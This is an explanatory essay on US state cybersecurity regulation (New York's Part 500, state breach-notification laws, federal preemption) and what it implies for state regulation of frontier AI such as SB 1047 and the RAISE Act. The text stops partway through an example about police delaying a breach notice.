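# State cybersecurity regulation alongside federal security agencies, and what it shows about state regulation of frontier AI

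## Who regulates cybersecurity in the United States, and why is frontier AI compared with it?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from intrusion and damage. In the United States, the states and the federal government both regulate it, and no single statute divides the work between them. For more than twenty years, states have required organisations to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data, and since 2017 New York has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to run security programmes. Federal regulators set rules for many of the same banks, and for hospitals, pipelines and listed companies. Federal security agencies pursue the foreign governments and criminal gangs that break in.

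The dispute over who should regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) is a newer version of the same problem. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models, and the firms supplying their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, with a new state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. In a letter to the bill's author, under the heading "National security matters should be regulated at the federal level", OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks belong with the White House, the Commerce Department and the defence and intelligence agencies.

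Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it picked out models by size and cost and ignored where people would use them. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) expressly disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national-security implications, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. Some opponents did not rely on security arguments. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the science of AI safety was too immature to build requirements on, and that the bill would discourage open-source releases.

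If OpenAI's argument holds, it also applies to cybersecurity, which is a national-security matter too. Kosseff (2018), in *Hamiltonian Cybersecurity*, calls cyberattacks an existential challenge to national security, and describes how state legislatures filled the gap when Congress passed no comprehensive security law for private companies. He thinks they filled it badly, with laws that vary widely, are out of date and sometimes conflict. In recent years states have moved further into security policy. They have tried to ban TikTok, barred their police from using Chinese-made drones and restricted land purchases by Chinese nationals, all outside any federal programme. Deeks and Eichensehr (2025), in *Federalism and the New National Security*, call this "entrepreneurial federalism". States clearly do act on security, but it is much less clear how well they do it and how much they burden the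 federal agencies.

### The agencies and their powers

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) licenses and supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms. It can write binding rules, send in examiners, fine a firm and, as a last resort, revoke its licence. Its cybersecurity regulation is 23 NYCRR Part 500 (Part 500). Other states have banking and insurance departments with broadly similar powers. State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, mostly enforce statutes that the legislature wrote, including consumer-protection laws and breach-notification laws, which require organisations to disclose data breaches. They can demand documents, sue and win penalties, often jointly with attorneys general in other states. But they don't supervise companies day to day, so they tend to act after the damage is done.

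Federal sector regulators each supervise one industry or market. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examine banks. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces security rules for medical data, the Transportation Security Administration issues security directives to pipelines and airlines, and the Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose serious breaches to investors. Most of these agencies can make rules and punish violations. How closely they supervise varies a lot. Bank examiners work inside the largest banks all year, while HHS mostly investigates after a complaint or a breach. State and federal oversight can also overlap. The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) and a federal regulator both oversee the same security controls at a bank with a New York charter.

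The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security, mainly advises. It warns the public about software flaws that attackers are exploiting, scans the systems of organisations that ask for it, and helps victims recover. It can order federal civilian agencies to fix a flaw, but it has no general power to order private companies to do so or to fine them for weak security. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gave it a role closer to a regulator's. Under the Act, CISA writes a rule setting out which companies must report serious incidents and ransom payments, and it can subpoena companies that fail to report.

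The FBI investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the United States. With a court's approval it can search premises and seize servers, and federal prosecutors bring the cases. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects military and classified systems. The CIA and the other members of the intelligence community collect and analyse intelligence about the foreign governments behind many attacks. None of these agencies sets general security standards for private business, and the NSA cannot inspect a hospital even if it knows that a foreign service is targeting hospitals. State officials can require businesses to have defences, but they have no foreign intelligence service of their own and know less about the attackers than the federal agencies do.

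### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sets out the main types. To illustrate them, suppose a state requires makers of internet-connected door locks to repair any known security flaw within ten days, and Congress then passes a Lock Act that gives them thirty days.

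If the Lock Act contains the sentence "no state may set a deadline for repairing lock software", the state rule can no longer be enforced. This is called express preemption, and the only remaining question is what the sentence covers.

Even if the Act never mentions the states, a court could strike down the ten-day rule under conflict preemption for either of two reasons. The first is that nobody could obey both laws, as would happen if the Act forbade makers to send out a repair until a federal laboratory had tested it for twenty days. The second is that the state rule is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. A maker could meet both the state's ten-day deadline and a federal thirty-day deadline by finishing a repair within ten days, but Congress might have chosen thirty because rushed repairs had been locking people out of their homes.

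Field preemption is more drastic. If the Act created a federal office that licensed every maker, approved every design and inspected every factory, a court might infer that Congress had left the states no room to regulate. Even a state rule identical to the federal thirty-day rule would then be invalid. Courts are reluctant to infer this, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has refused to treat a detailed federal scheme as enough by itself.

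Congress can settle much of this in advance through a statute's wording. A federal floor lets states require more than the federal rule does, and a federal ceiling bars them from doing so. If the federal deadline is thirty days, the stricter ten-day rule survives under a floor but not under a ceiling. A savings clause preserves specified state laws. For example, the Lock Act might let a burgled customer sue a maker under state law even if the maker met the federal deadline. Courts can still find a suit preempted despite a savings clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on such a clause to hold that a car-safety statute did not expressly preempt injury suits, but then held that federal law impliedly preempted them.

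Members of Congress are now arguing over the same choice for AI, whether federal law should set a ceiling or a floor for state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, comes close to a ceiling. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though it would preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors and state procurement rules, among other things. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

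The executive branch has tried to override state AI laws without a new statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. Because an executive order is not an act of Congress, the task force still has to persuade a judge that an existing federal law or constitutional rule overrides the state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, has made this argument against each executive attempt to override state AI laws.

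Courts can also strike down a state law when Congress has not legislated on the subject. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine the Supreme Court inferred from Congress's power over interstate trade, states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or impose burdens on interstate trade that clearly exceed the local benefits. *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that the Court narrowed the doctrine in 2023 when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states.

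That ruling weakens but doesn't refute Kosseff's claim, made five years earlier, that state cybersecurity laws may violate the doctrine. He objected partly that state laws conflict with one another, and the justices left open how courts should treat a company that faces incompatible demands from two states.

### The state frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main state measures on frontier AI since the veto. They apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadly, they require these companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, as each law defines them.

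Frontier AI is compared with cybersecurity partly because state laws on both address some of the same harms. Before California and New York enacted their frontier AI laws, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed the pending bills in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* and listed large-scale cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among the risks the bills targeted. The two fields also share a regulator in New York, which placed DIGIT, the office that implements the RAISE Act, inside DFS, the department that already enforces Part 500. Both are cases of security-adjacent state regulation, in which a state writes a rule to protect its residents or markets and the rule touches matters that federal security agencies handle.

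### Law, capacity and interference

OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that frontier models must be regulated at the federal level. The second is that federal agencies have the resources and knowledge to do it. The third is that states would dilute federal expertise and fragment national policy by competing for scarce experts.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so anyone arguing that federal law preempts a state AI law has little federal law to rely on. Courts also presume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers to protect health and safety unless it clearly means to. The Congressional Research Service warns that the Supreme Court applies this presumption inconsistently and has declined to apply it in maritime commerce, where the federal government has long had a significant presence.

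A link to national security doesn't by itself rule out state regulation either. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the state's motive was economic. That precedent gives less support to a state AI law whose stated purpose is safety. Deeks and Eichensehr worry that judges will rely on old foreign-affairs cases with sweeping language about federal power, and they urge courts to use the narrowest available ground for preemption. Their examples, though, are state measures concerning China and Russia, some of which they think courts have good reason to strike down.

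OpenAI has a fair point about whether states have the capacity to regulate well. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress has preempted state law on new technologies, one recurring purpose was to draw on federal expertise, such as that of the thousands of scientists at the Food and Drug Administration. Within AI, they think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development. But the expertise a state needs depends on what its law requires. A state would need biologists and probably classified information to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but not to check whether a company filed an incident report on time.

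State cybersecurity regulation could interfere with federal security work. A notice that state law requires a company to send could alert an intruder whom the FBI is still watching, and staff who are filling in forms for several regulators have less time to repair systems. But Deeks and Eichensehr argue that states sometimes fill gaps in federal protection, and that their resistance can push federal officials to explain themselves and notice drawbacks they had missed.

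A state's legal authority, its expertise and its effect on federal agencies are separate issues. A state might have the legal right to collect incident reports and cause the FBI no trouble by doing so, yet employ nobody able to understand them. That state would need to hire engineers, whereas one whose law was challenged as preempted would need a favourable court ruling. Opponents of broad preemption can still favour a federal lead on the gravest risks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December 2026 that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud while Washington handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His own bill would nonetheless make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents to a state.

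OpenAI's position has also shifted. It had asked California to leave the subject alone, but in a later letter to Newsom it asked the state to harmonise its rules with federal and global safety guidelines. That complaint is mostly about interference rather than law.

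## How does New York's financial cybersecurity rule work beside the federal bank regulators?

New York adopted Part 500 in 2017, before any other state had a comparable rule for financial firms. In its proposal, DFS wrote that cyberattacks were increasing steadily and that every institution it regulates should be required to meet minimum standards. Federal agencies already had security guidelines for banks, but those left much of the detail to each bank and its examiners. Part 500 required specific controls and made senior officials certify compliance every year.

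### What the rule requires

Most of the rule's current text is in DFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). The rule applies to anyone who operates, or is required to operate, under a licence, charter, registration or similar authorisation under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws. This includes insurers and their agents, state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, mortgage servicers and money transmitters. It covers them "regardless of whether the covered entity is also regulated by other government agencies". Part 500 has no federal equivalence clause, which would let a firm satisfy the state by meeting a designated federal rule.

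Small firms are partly exempt if they have fewer than 20 employees and contractors, under $7.5 million in annual revenue for three years running, or under $15 million in assets. They don't have to conduct penetration tests, appoint a security chief or meet certain other requirements, but they must still assess their risks, report incidents and certify compliance.

Every covered firm starts with a risk assessment, which identifies what systems and data it has, how an attacker might get at them and how well its existing controls would protect them. The firm must update the assessment at least once a year and whenever a change in its business or technology materially alters the risk. An insurer that moved its claims files to an outside cloud provider, for example, would have to reassess who could reach the files and what security to demand from the provider.

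The rest of the programme depends on this assessment, so one rule can apply to both a global insurer and a regional lender. But a firm can write a poor assessment and then build a poor programme on it, and DFS keeps finding firms that have done so. Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* (2026) summarises a September 2026 letter in which DFS listed recurring gaps, including out-of-date inventories and assessments that had no demonstrable effect on a firm's policies or spending.

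Each firm must appoint a qualified chief information security officer (CISO) to run its cybersecurity programme. The CISO may work for an affiliate or an outside contractor, but the firm remains responsible for complying. The CISO must report to the board in writing at least once a year. The directors must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with advisers' help if they need it.

Once a year a qualified tester, who may be an employee, has to do a penetration test, which means trying to break into the firm's systems from both outside and inside the network. The firm also runs automated scans for flaws, with the frequency based on its risk assessment, and must fix the most dangerous flaws first.

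Since November 2025, anyone logging in to any of a firm's systems has had to use multi-factor authentication, which means proving their identity in two different ways, such as with a password and a physical token. The firm's CISO can approve an alternative in writing if it is at least as secure. Firms with the small-firm exemption must require multi-factor authentication only for remote access and for accounts with special powers.

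By 15 April each year, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its CISO sign either a certification that the firm materially complied with Part 500 during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment also lists the sections the firm failed to meet and says when it will fix the problems or confirms that it already has. The firm keeps the supporting records for five years so that DFS can inspect them. If the firm has given DFS false or misleading information, the superintendent who heads the department considers that when setting a penalty.

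A firm must notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred at the firm, an affiliate or an outside supplier. An incident counts if it is reasonably likely to do material harm to the firm's normal operations, if ransomware gets into a material part of the firm's systems, or if it affects the firm and the firm has to report it to any other government body or supervisor.

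If the firm pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours. Within 30 days it must also explain why it had to pay, what alternatives it considered and how it checked that the payment was legal. Those checks must cover compliance with the rules of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the Treasury office that administers economic sanctions. This requirement connects Part 500 to federal security policy, because some ransomware gangs are under sanctions. DFS has no role in deciding who is sanctioned and only requires the firm to show that it checked.

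### The 2023 amendment

DFS added several of these duties in 2023. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023), DFS said it made the changes because attackers had become more sophisticated, attacks were common and fairly easy to carry out, and firms could now buy additional controls at a reasonable cost.

The 2017 version let a firm skip the annual penetration test if it monitored its systems continuously. It required multi-factor authentication mainly for people connecting to the internal network from outside, and gave a text message as an example of a second factor. The DFS amendment rightly deletes that example, because criminals can defeat text-message codes by hijacking the phone number. It also adds a duty to report ransom payments.

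The amendment put extra duties on the largest firms, which it calls Class A companies. A firm qualifies if it has at least $20 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue from business in New York, and the firm and its affiliates together have more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in annual revenue worldwide. Affiliates count only if they share systems or security resources with the firm.

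Class A companies must have their security programmes independently audited, though the auditors can be their own employees as long as the managers they audit cannot influence their decisions. They also need tools to control and monitor privileged accounts, which can change a system's settings or create other accounts. They must block commonly used passwords, collect their security logs in one place, and use software that monitors for unusual activity, such as an intruder moving from one machine to another.

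DFS phased the changes in over two years. Firms had 30 days to comply with the new notice rules and a year to comply with the new governance and incident-planning rules. The last requirements, wider use of multi-factor authentication and a full inventory of systems, took effect on 1 November 2025 (Hinshaw, *Are Your Cybersecurity Controls Ready*, 2025). The inventory records who owns each system, where it is and when its maker will stop supporting it, which should help a firm find vulnerable machines quickly when a new flaw is published.

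### The state licence and the national banks

DFS can impose all this because the firms need its permission to do business. The superintendent issued the amendment under general powers in the state's existing financial laws, so New York did not need a separate cybersecurity statute. Part 500 can also apply to firms based in other states. An Ohio insurer, for example, needs a New York licence to sell policies there, and Part 500 applies to it as a licence holder.

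A national bank gets its charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and needs no banking licence from New York, so Part 500 doesn't cover it. This is a big gap in the rule, since JPMorgan Chase and Citibank are both national banks. The rule does cover an affiliate of a national bank that sells insurance under a New York licence.

DFS couldn't close the gap just by rewriting its definition of a covered firm. The National Bank Act of 1864 bars anyone from exercising "visitorial powers" over a national bank except as federal law or the courts allow. "Visitorial powers" is an old legal term for a government's right to supervise a corporation, including inspecting its books and correcting abuses.

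The Supreme Court decided the scope of this ban in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). In 2005 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, had asked several national banks, "in lieu of subpoena", for unpublished information about their lending. He wanted to know whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him, relying on an OCC regulation that barred states from inspecting national banks and also from bringing enforcement actions against them.

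The Court rejected the bar on enforcement actions by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that supervising a corporation and enforcing the law against it are different powers, and that the National Bank Act takes only supervision away from the states. He thought it would be bizarre to let a state law bind national banks but forbid the state to enforce it. A state attorney general can therefore sue a national bank under a valid state law. Like any other litigant, the attorney general has to file a complaint, survive a motion to dismiss and follow the rules of discovery.

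The Court still held that New York's attorney general could not subpoena national banks on his own authority, which is the part of the ruling that matters most for Part 500. The Congressional Research Service explains that administrative subpoenas, examinations and other administrative oversight all count as visitation, so states can't use them on national banks. DFS relies on those powers to run Part 500, and without them New York could act against a national bank only by suing it.

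The practical case for a single supervisor is that it avoids duplicate examinations. In *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007), the Supreme Court worried about "multiple audits and surveillance under rival oversight regimes" and shielded national banks' operating subsidiaries from state supervisors. Congress removed the subsidiaries' protection in 2010 but kept the banks' own. The same worry applies to cybersecurity at a bank with a New York charter, where state and federal examiners could ask the security staff for the same evidence.

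### Federal rules for the same firms

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main federal law on the privacy and security of customers' financial data. It required financial regulators to set security standards for the firms they oversee. In response, the federal banking agencies issued guidelines in 2001 that require each bank to keep a written security programme, assess its risks, test its main controls, oversee its suppliers and report to its board at least once a year.

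The federal guidelines have much the same outline as Part 500 but leave more to the bank's judgment. They list measures such as encryption and access controls, and the bank must adopt those it concludes are appropriate. Part 500 requires encryption and multi-factor authentication, and a firm generally needs its CISO's written approval to use something else. The practical difference may be small for a well-supervised bank, because federal examiners can press for the same controls in person, but it matters more for firms that rarely see an examiner.

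Unlike banks, insurers have no federal examiner whose work DFS could duplicate, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act left their security standards to state insurance authorities.

New York required prompt notice of incidents before the federal banking agencies did. DFS had required notice within 72 hours for about four years when the agencies finished their own rule in 2021. FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) acknowledged that, before the rule, banks had no general federal duty to notify their regulators promptly of a serious computer-security incident.

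OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* requires a bank to notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a "notification incident", which broadly means one that has materially disrupted its operations or is reasonably likely to. The rule also applies to small banks (OCC, *Computer-Security Incident Notification*, 2021). A bank's suppliers must tell it as soon as possible about incidents that materially disrupt their services for four hours or more.

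If ransomware shuts down the payment systems of a bank with a New York charter, the bank has to tell the Federal Reserve or the FDIC within 36 hours. It must also notify DFS, because Part 500 covers any incident affecting the firm that it must report to another government body. But if thieves copy customer files without disrupting anything, the bank may have to notify DFS without owing a notice under the 36-hour rule. (Older federal guidance separately tells banks to report the theft of sensitive customer data.) Because one form can't replace the other, banks face duplicate reporting even without CISA's planned reporting rule.

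Mortgage brokers, payday lenders, tax preparers and money transmitters are financial firms but not banks. Their federal security rule is the Safeguards Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued under Gramm-Leach-Bliley. Since the FTC revised it in 2021, the rule has required a written risk assessment, a qualified person in charge of security, encryption and multi-factor authentication, with lighter duties for firms that hold data on few consumers. A New York mortgage broker has to follow both this rule and Part 500. The FTC enforces its rule by investigating firms and bringing cases, often after a breach. It doesn't send in examiners as a bank supervisor does, so DFS is much more likely to look at the broker's security before anything has gone wrong.

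### The savings clause

Congress put a savings clause into Gramm-Leach-Bliley so that the federal standards would not be a ceiling on state rules. Under that clause, the U.S. Code's *Relation to State laws*, the Act's privacy and security provisions may not be read as "superseding, altering, or affecting any statute, regulation, order, or interpretation" in force in a state, unless the state rule is inconsistent with them, and then "only to the extent of the inconsistency".

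Under the next subsection, a state rule is not inconsistent with the Act if it "affords any person" greater protection than the Act does (Pepper, Ross and Diamond, *Relationship of GLBA to State Privacy, Data Breach, and Insurance Laws*, 2023). Suppose federal standards allowed a lender to protect customers' accounts with a password alone, while a state also required a token. The state rule would survive because it would give customers more protection. If the state also banned a privacy notice that the Act requires, the ban would fail but the token requirement would stand.

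Gramm-Leach-Bliley sets a federal floor, so New York could write a stricter rule without waiting for Congress, and federal agencies can later raise their own standards without overriding the state's. The drawback is that a firm operating nationally may have to meet several stricter state rules at once.

The clause gives state law only limited protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, determines whether a state rule gives greater protection. The clause also limits only the preemptive effect of Gramm-Leach-Bliley, so other federal statutes can still preempt state law. Even if a stricter state security rule is consistent with Gramm-Leach-Bliley, the National Bank Act still keeps state examiners out of national banks.

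### How the rule spread

In October 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate, adopted a model law on data security. It takes effect only in states that enact it, and more than twenty have enacted versions. The model law shares Part 500's core requirements, including a risk assessment, a written security programme and notice to the insurance commissioner within 72 hours. According to a drafting note, an insurer that complies with Part 500 is meant to count as complying with the model law too.

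That partly answers Kosseff's complaint that state cybersecurity laws vary and conflict, at least for insurers. An insurer that builds its programme to New York's standard will already meet most of the other adopting states' requirements. But each legislature can alter the model law's wording, so the insurer's lawyers still have to check each state's law.

The FTC, a federal regulator, borrowed from Part 500 too. *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), a slide presentation on the New York rule, calls Part 500 the model for the FTC Safeguards Rule, the insurance commissioners' law and a model law that state bank supervisors wrote for non-bank firms. The FTC's own account supports the claim about the Safeguards Rule. When it proposed revising that rule in 2019, it said it had based the changes primarily on Part 500 and the insurance model law.

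The FTC borrowed its testing requirement from an earlier version of Part 500. The FTC's rule lets firms choose between effective continuous monitoring and a combination of annual penetration tests and vulnerability assessments at least every six months. Part 500 offered nearly the same choice until DFS deleted it in 2023. A New York mortgage broker that relies on continuous monitoring alone could therefore satisfy the FTC's testing requirement and still break the state's.

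A federal agency and many states copied Part 500, which suggests they thought it was workable. Their copying isn't evidence that the rule reduces breaches, because regulators also copy rules that merely look sensible, and they began copying this one before anyone had much experience with it.

### Two enforcement cases

In April 2026 two Delta Dental companies, which provide dental insurance, agreed to pay DFS $2.25 million. According to Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS* (2026), attackers in 2023 used a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal about 60,000 files containing names, Social Security numbers and health information. Delta Dental learned of the incident in June and determined in July that it affected consumer data, but didn't notify DFS until 15 December. DFS also alleged that the company had lengthened MOVEit's default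 retention settings, so it still held files it should have deleted, and that it had no adequate written incident response policy.

Delta Dental could hardly have patched a flaw that nobody had told it about, but deleting old files sooner would have left less to steal. It was also responsible for giving notice late.

The case also shows that the state rule adds to a federal one. Mondaq's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* (2026) concludes that a health insurer can comply with HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and still violate Part 500, which requires firms to dispose of personal data they no longer need. It also describes an August 2025 settlement with Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator. DFS alleged that Healthplex had not fully implemented multi-factor authentication and that this contributed to the exposure of customer data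 after a phishing attack.

DFS announced a smaller case in August 2026, saying in *New York State Department of Financial Services Secures Cybersecurity Settlement* that Order Express, a money transmitter, would pay $250,000. Ransomware had encrypted just over half of the company's servers in September 2022, according to National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*. Order Express reported the attack on time. DFS then investigated and alleged that the company's risk assessment focused too little on its own cyber risks, and that its software update policy covered only some of the outside software it used. The company had a limited exemption from Part 500, but small firms must still meet both requirements.

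Order Express's prompt report led to an investigation and eventually a fine, which could discourage other firms from reporting. DFS did take the company's cooperation into account, along with its size and revenue. Comparing the two penalties doesn't show how much a firm gains by reporting on time, because Delta Dental is much larger and had different failings.

Delta Dental settled almost three years after the theft, and Order Express almost four years after the ransomware attack. The fines may have pushed other firms to check their controls, but they came far too late to help the people whose data the thieves took. All three companies are also outside the banking agencies' day-to-day supervision, and a state examiner adds the most at firms like these.

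### The May 2026 letters on frontier AI

On 21 May 2026 DFS sent the firms it regulates two letters about rising cyber risk. Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026) report in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI* that DFS used the first to warn that frontier models can "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" with which people find and exploit software flaws. They think DFS was probably responding to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

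The second letter lists defences for periods of unusually high threat and gives the release of frontier models as one possible cause. It suggests that firms patch internet-facing systems faster, limit changes to multi-factor enrolment, review intelligence about current threats and test whether they can restore their backups. For AI in particular, DFS wants firms to test AI-written code more thoroughly before using it and to work with suppliers on finding and fixing flaws. Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks* (2026) adds that DFS recommends that firms consider replacing outdated systems.

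Neither letter imposes new legal duties, and both leave a firm to decide which measures suit it, but a firm would be unwise to ignore them. National Law Review's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that DFS has often issued non-binding guidance and later used it as a benchmark in examinations and enforcement. Examiners can also raise the subject under Part 500, which requires a firm to update its risk assessment when a change in technology materially alters its risk. In its September letter, DFS gave frontier AI models as an example of such a change. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026) says that letter is the department's seventh on cybersecurity since January and predicts that examiners will use it as their standard.

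Letters let DFS respond to a new model within weeks, whereas the 2023 amendment took almost a year from first published proposal to adoption. But DFS published that proposal and a revised version before adopting the amendment, and it can send a letter without first publishing a draft. If examiners treat the letters' suggestions as requirements, firms will have had less chance to object than they would with a formal rule.

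The letters also require little AI expertise from DFS, which can ask whether a bank patches its servers in time without testing any model. The letters are not addressed to the companies that build the models, and DIGIT deals with those companies under the RAISE Act.

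## How do state breach-notification laws make room for police and national security?

Breach-notification laws can require almost any organisation that holds personal data to notify people of a breach, whereas Part 500 binds only firms that New York's financial laws cover. A bank reports an incident to DFS privately, but when a company writes to 50,000 customers, the intruder will probably hear about it too. Even the earliest breach-notification laws therefore let police delay a notice.

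### From California to fifty states

California enacted the first breach-notification law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. Earlier in 2002, hackers had broken into a state data centre holding payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, who learned of it only weeks later. In the act, the Legislature cited the attorney general's advice that identity-theft victims "must act quickly to minimize the damage". Someone who knows a thief has her Social Security number can freeze her credit before the thief borrows money in her name.

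California's law applied to any business operating in the state that held residents' data, wherever it had its headquarters. In autumn 2004 ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, discovered that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. In February 2005 it first notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required notice. Attorneys general in other states demanded to know whether the criminals had their residents' records too, and ChoicePoint then notified roughly 110,000 people in the rest of the country.

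After that, a company with customers in many states had little to gain by notifying only those in California. News of the breach would get out anyway, and the other customers would ask why they had not been told. California's law changed what companies did nationally before most states had passed their own laws.

Other legislatures copied it, many in 2005 and 2006. Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in March 2018. Every state now has such a law, as do the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, according to ION Analytics' *State Cybersecurity Laws*.

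### What the laws require

Each law lists the data it protects, usually a person's name with something a thief could exploit, such as a Social Security number or a bank account number and its password. Encrypted data generally isn't covered unless the thief also got the key. The lists have grown, and California's now includes genetic data and records from automatic licence-plate readers.

The laws also differ over what triggers the duty to notify. New York requires notice if an intruder gained access to the data, and California requires it if someone is reasonably believed to have acquired the data. Virginia requires notice only if the organisation reasonably believes the breach has caused or will cause identity theft or other fraud. Virginia's rule spares people from worrying about harmless incidents, but it leaves the judgment to the organisation that would have to admit the breach.

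Most states began with a flexible deadline, such as "without unreasonable delay". Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* counts six states that now require notice within 30 days, including California and New York, and thirty that still have a flexible deadline. Most of the others allow 45 or 60 days.

The table compares three current laws. California's column uses the text of the 2025 amendment, in force since January 2026, from GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025). New York's uses the New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025), and Virginia's uses the Code of Virginia's *Breach of personal information notification*.

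| | California | New York | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Someone acquired the data | Someone accessed or acquired the data | Someone accessed and acquired the data, and identity theft or fraud is likely or has occurred |
| **Deadline for telling residents** | 30 days, with extra time to establish the breach's scope and restore the system | 30 days | Without unreasonable delay |
| **Notice to state officials** | Attorney general, if more than 500 residents must get a notice | Attorney general, Department of State and State Police; also DFS for firms under Part 500 | Attorney general |
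| **Delay at the request of police** | Criminal investigation | Criminal investigation | Criminal or civil investigation, or homeland or national security |
| **Main enforcement** | Attorney general; injured customers can also sue | Attorney general; penalties up to $250,000 for knowing or reckless violations | Attorney general; penalties up to $150,000 per breach; individuals can recover direct losses |

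New York's deadline is stricter than California's even though both are 30 days. New York used to give companies extra time to work out how far a breach had spread, but the legislature removed it in December 2024, as the privacy-law blog Byte Back reports. If a company still can't tell after four weeks whose files the intruder opened, it has to notify everyone it reasonably believes the breach affected.

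New York makes one exception for low-risk incidents. A company doesn't have to send notice if an authorised employee exposed the data by mistake and the company decides that misuse or harm is unlikely. It must put its reasons in writing and keep them for five years. If the mistake affects more than 500 New Yorkers, it must also send the attorney general a copy within ten days. Virginia doesn't require a company to write down why it thinks fraud is unlikely, so an official would find it harder to check a decision not to send notice.

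The three states also differ in how they treat firms covered by federal rules. Virginia counts a bank as complying with state law if it maintains notification procedures under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, and does the same for any organisation that follows the notification rules of its main regulator. New York doesn't require a firm to send customers a second notice if they have already received one under a federal rule, but the firm must still tell state officials about the breach. California lets a health provider follow HIPAA's rules on what a notice contains, but holds it to the state's deadline.

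New York's approach seems the best of the three because each customer gets one letter per breach and the state still finds out about it. But none of the three laws requires a company to tell the FBI or CISA, so a federal investigator may learn of a breach only if the company or a state official reports it.

Attorneys general often claim both that a company gave notice late and that its security was poor. The penalties for late notice alone are small for a large company. New York's penalty is the greater of $5,000 or up to $20 for each notice the company failed to send, with the per-notice total capped at $250,000. A court can impose it only if the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The attorney general can also recover people's actual losses. The bigger sums come from claims about poor security. ION Analytics puts Equifax's 2019 settlement with the states over its 2017 breach at $600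 million.

### How police delay a notice

Suppose a retailer in Fresno discovers on 1 March that someone has copied 20,000 customers' names and driver's licence numbers. Under California law, it has until 31 March to tell them. The retailer calls the FBI, whose agents have traced the thieves to a rented server and plan to seize it in April. If the retailer notifies customers before the seizure, the thieves may wipe the server and disappear.

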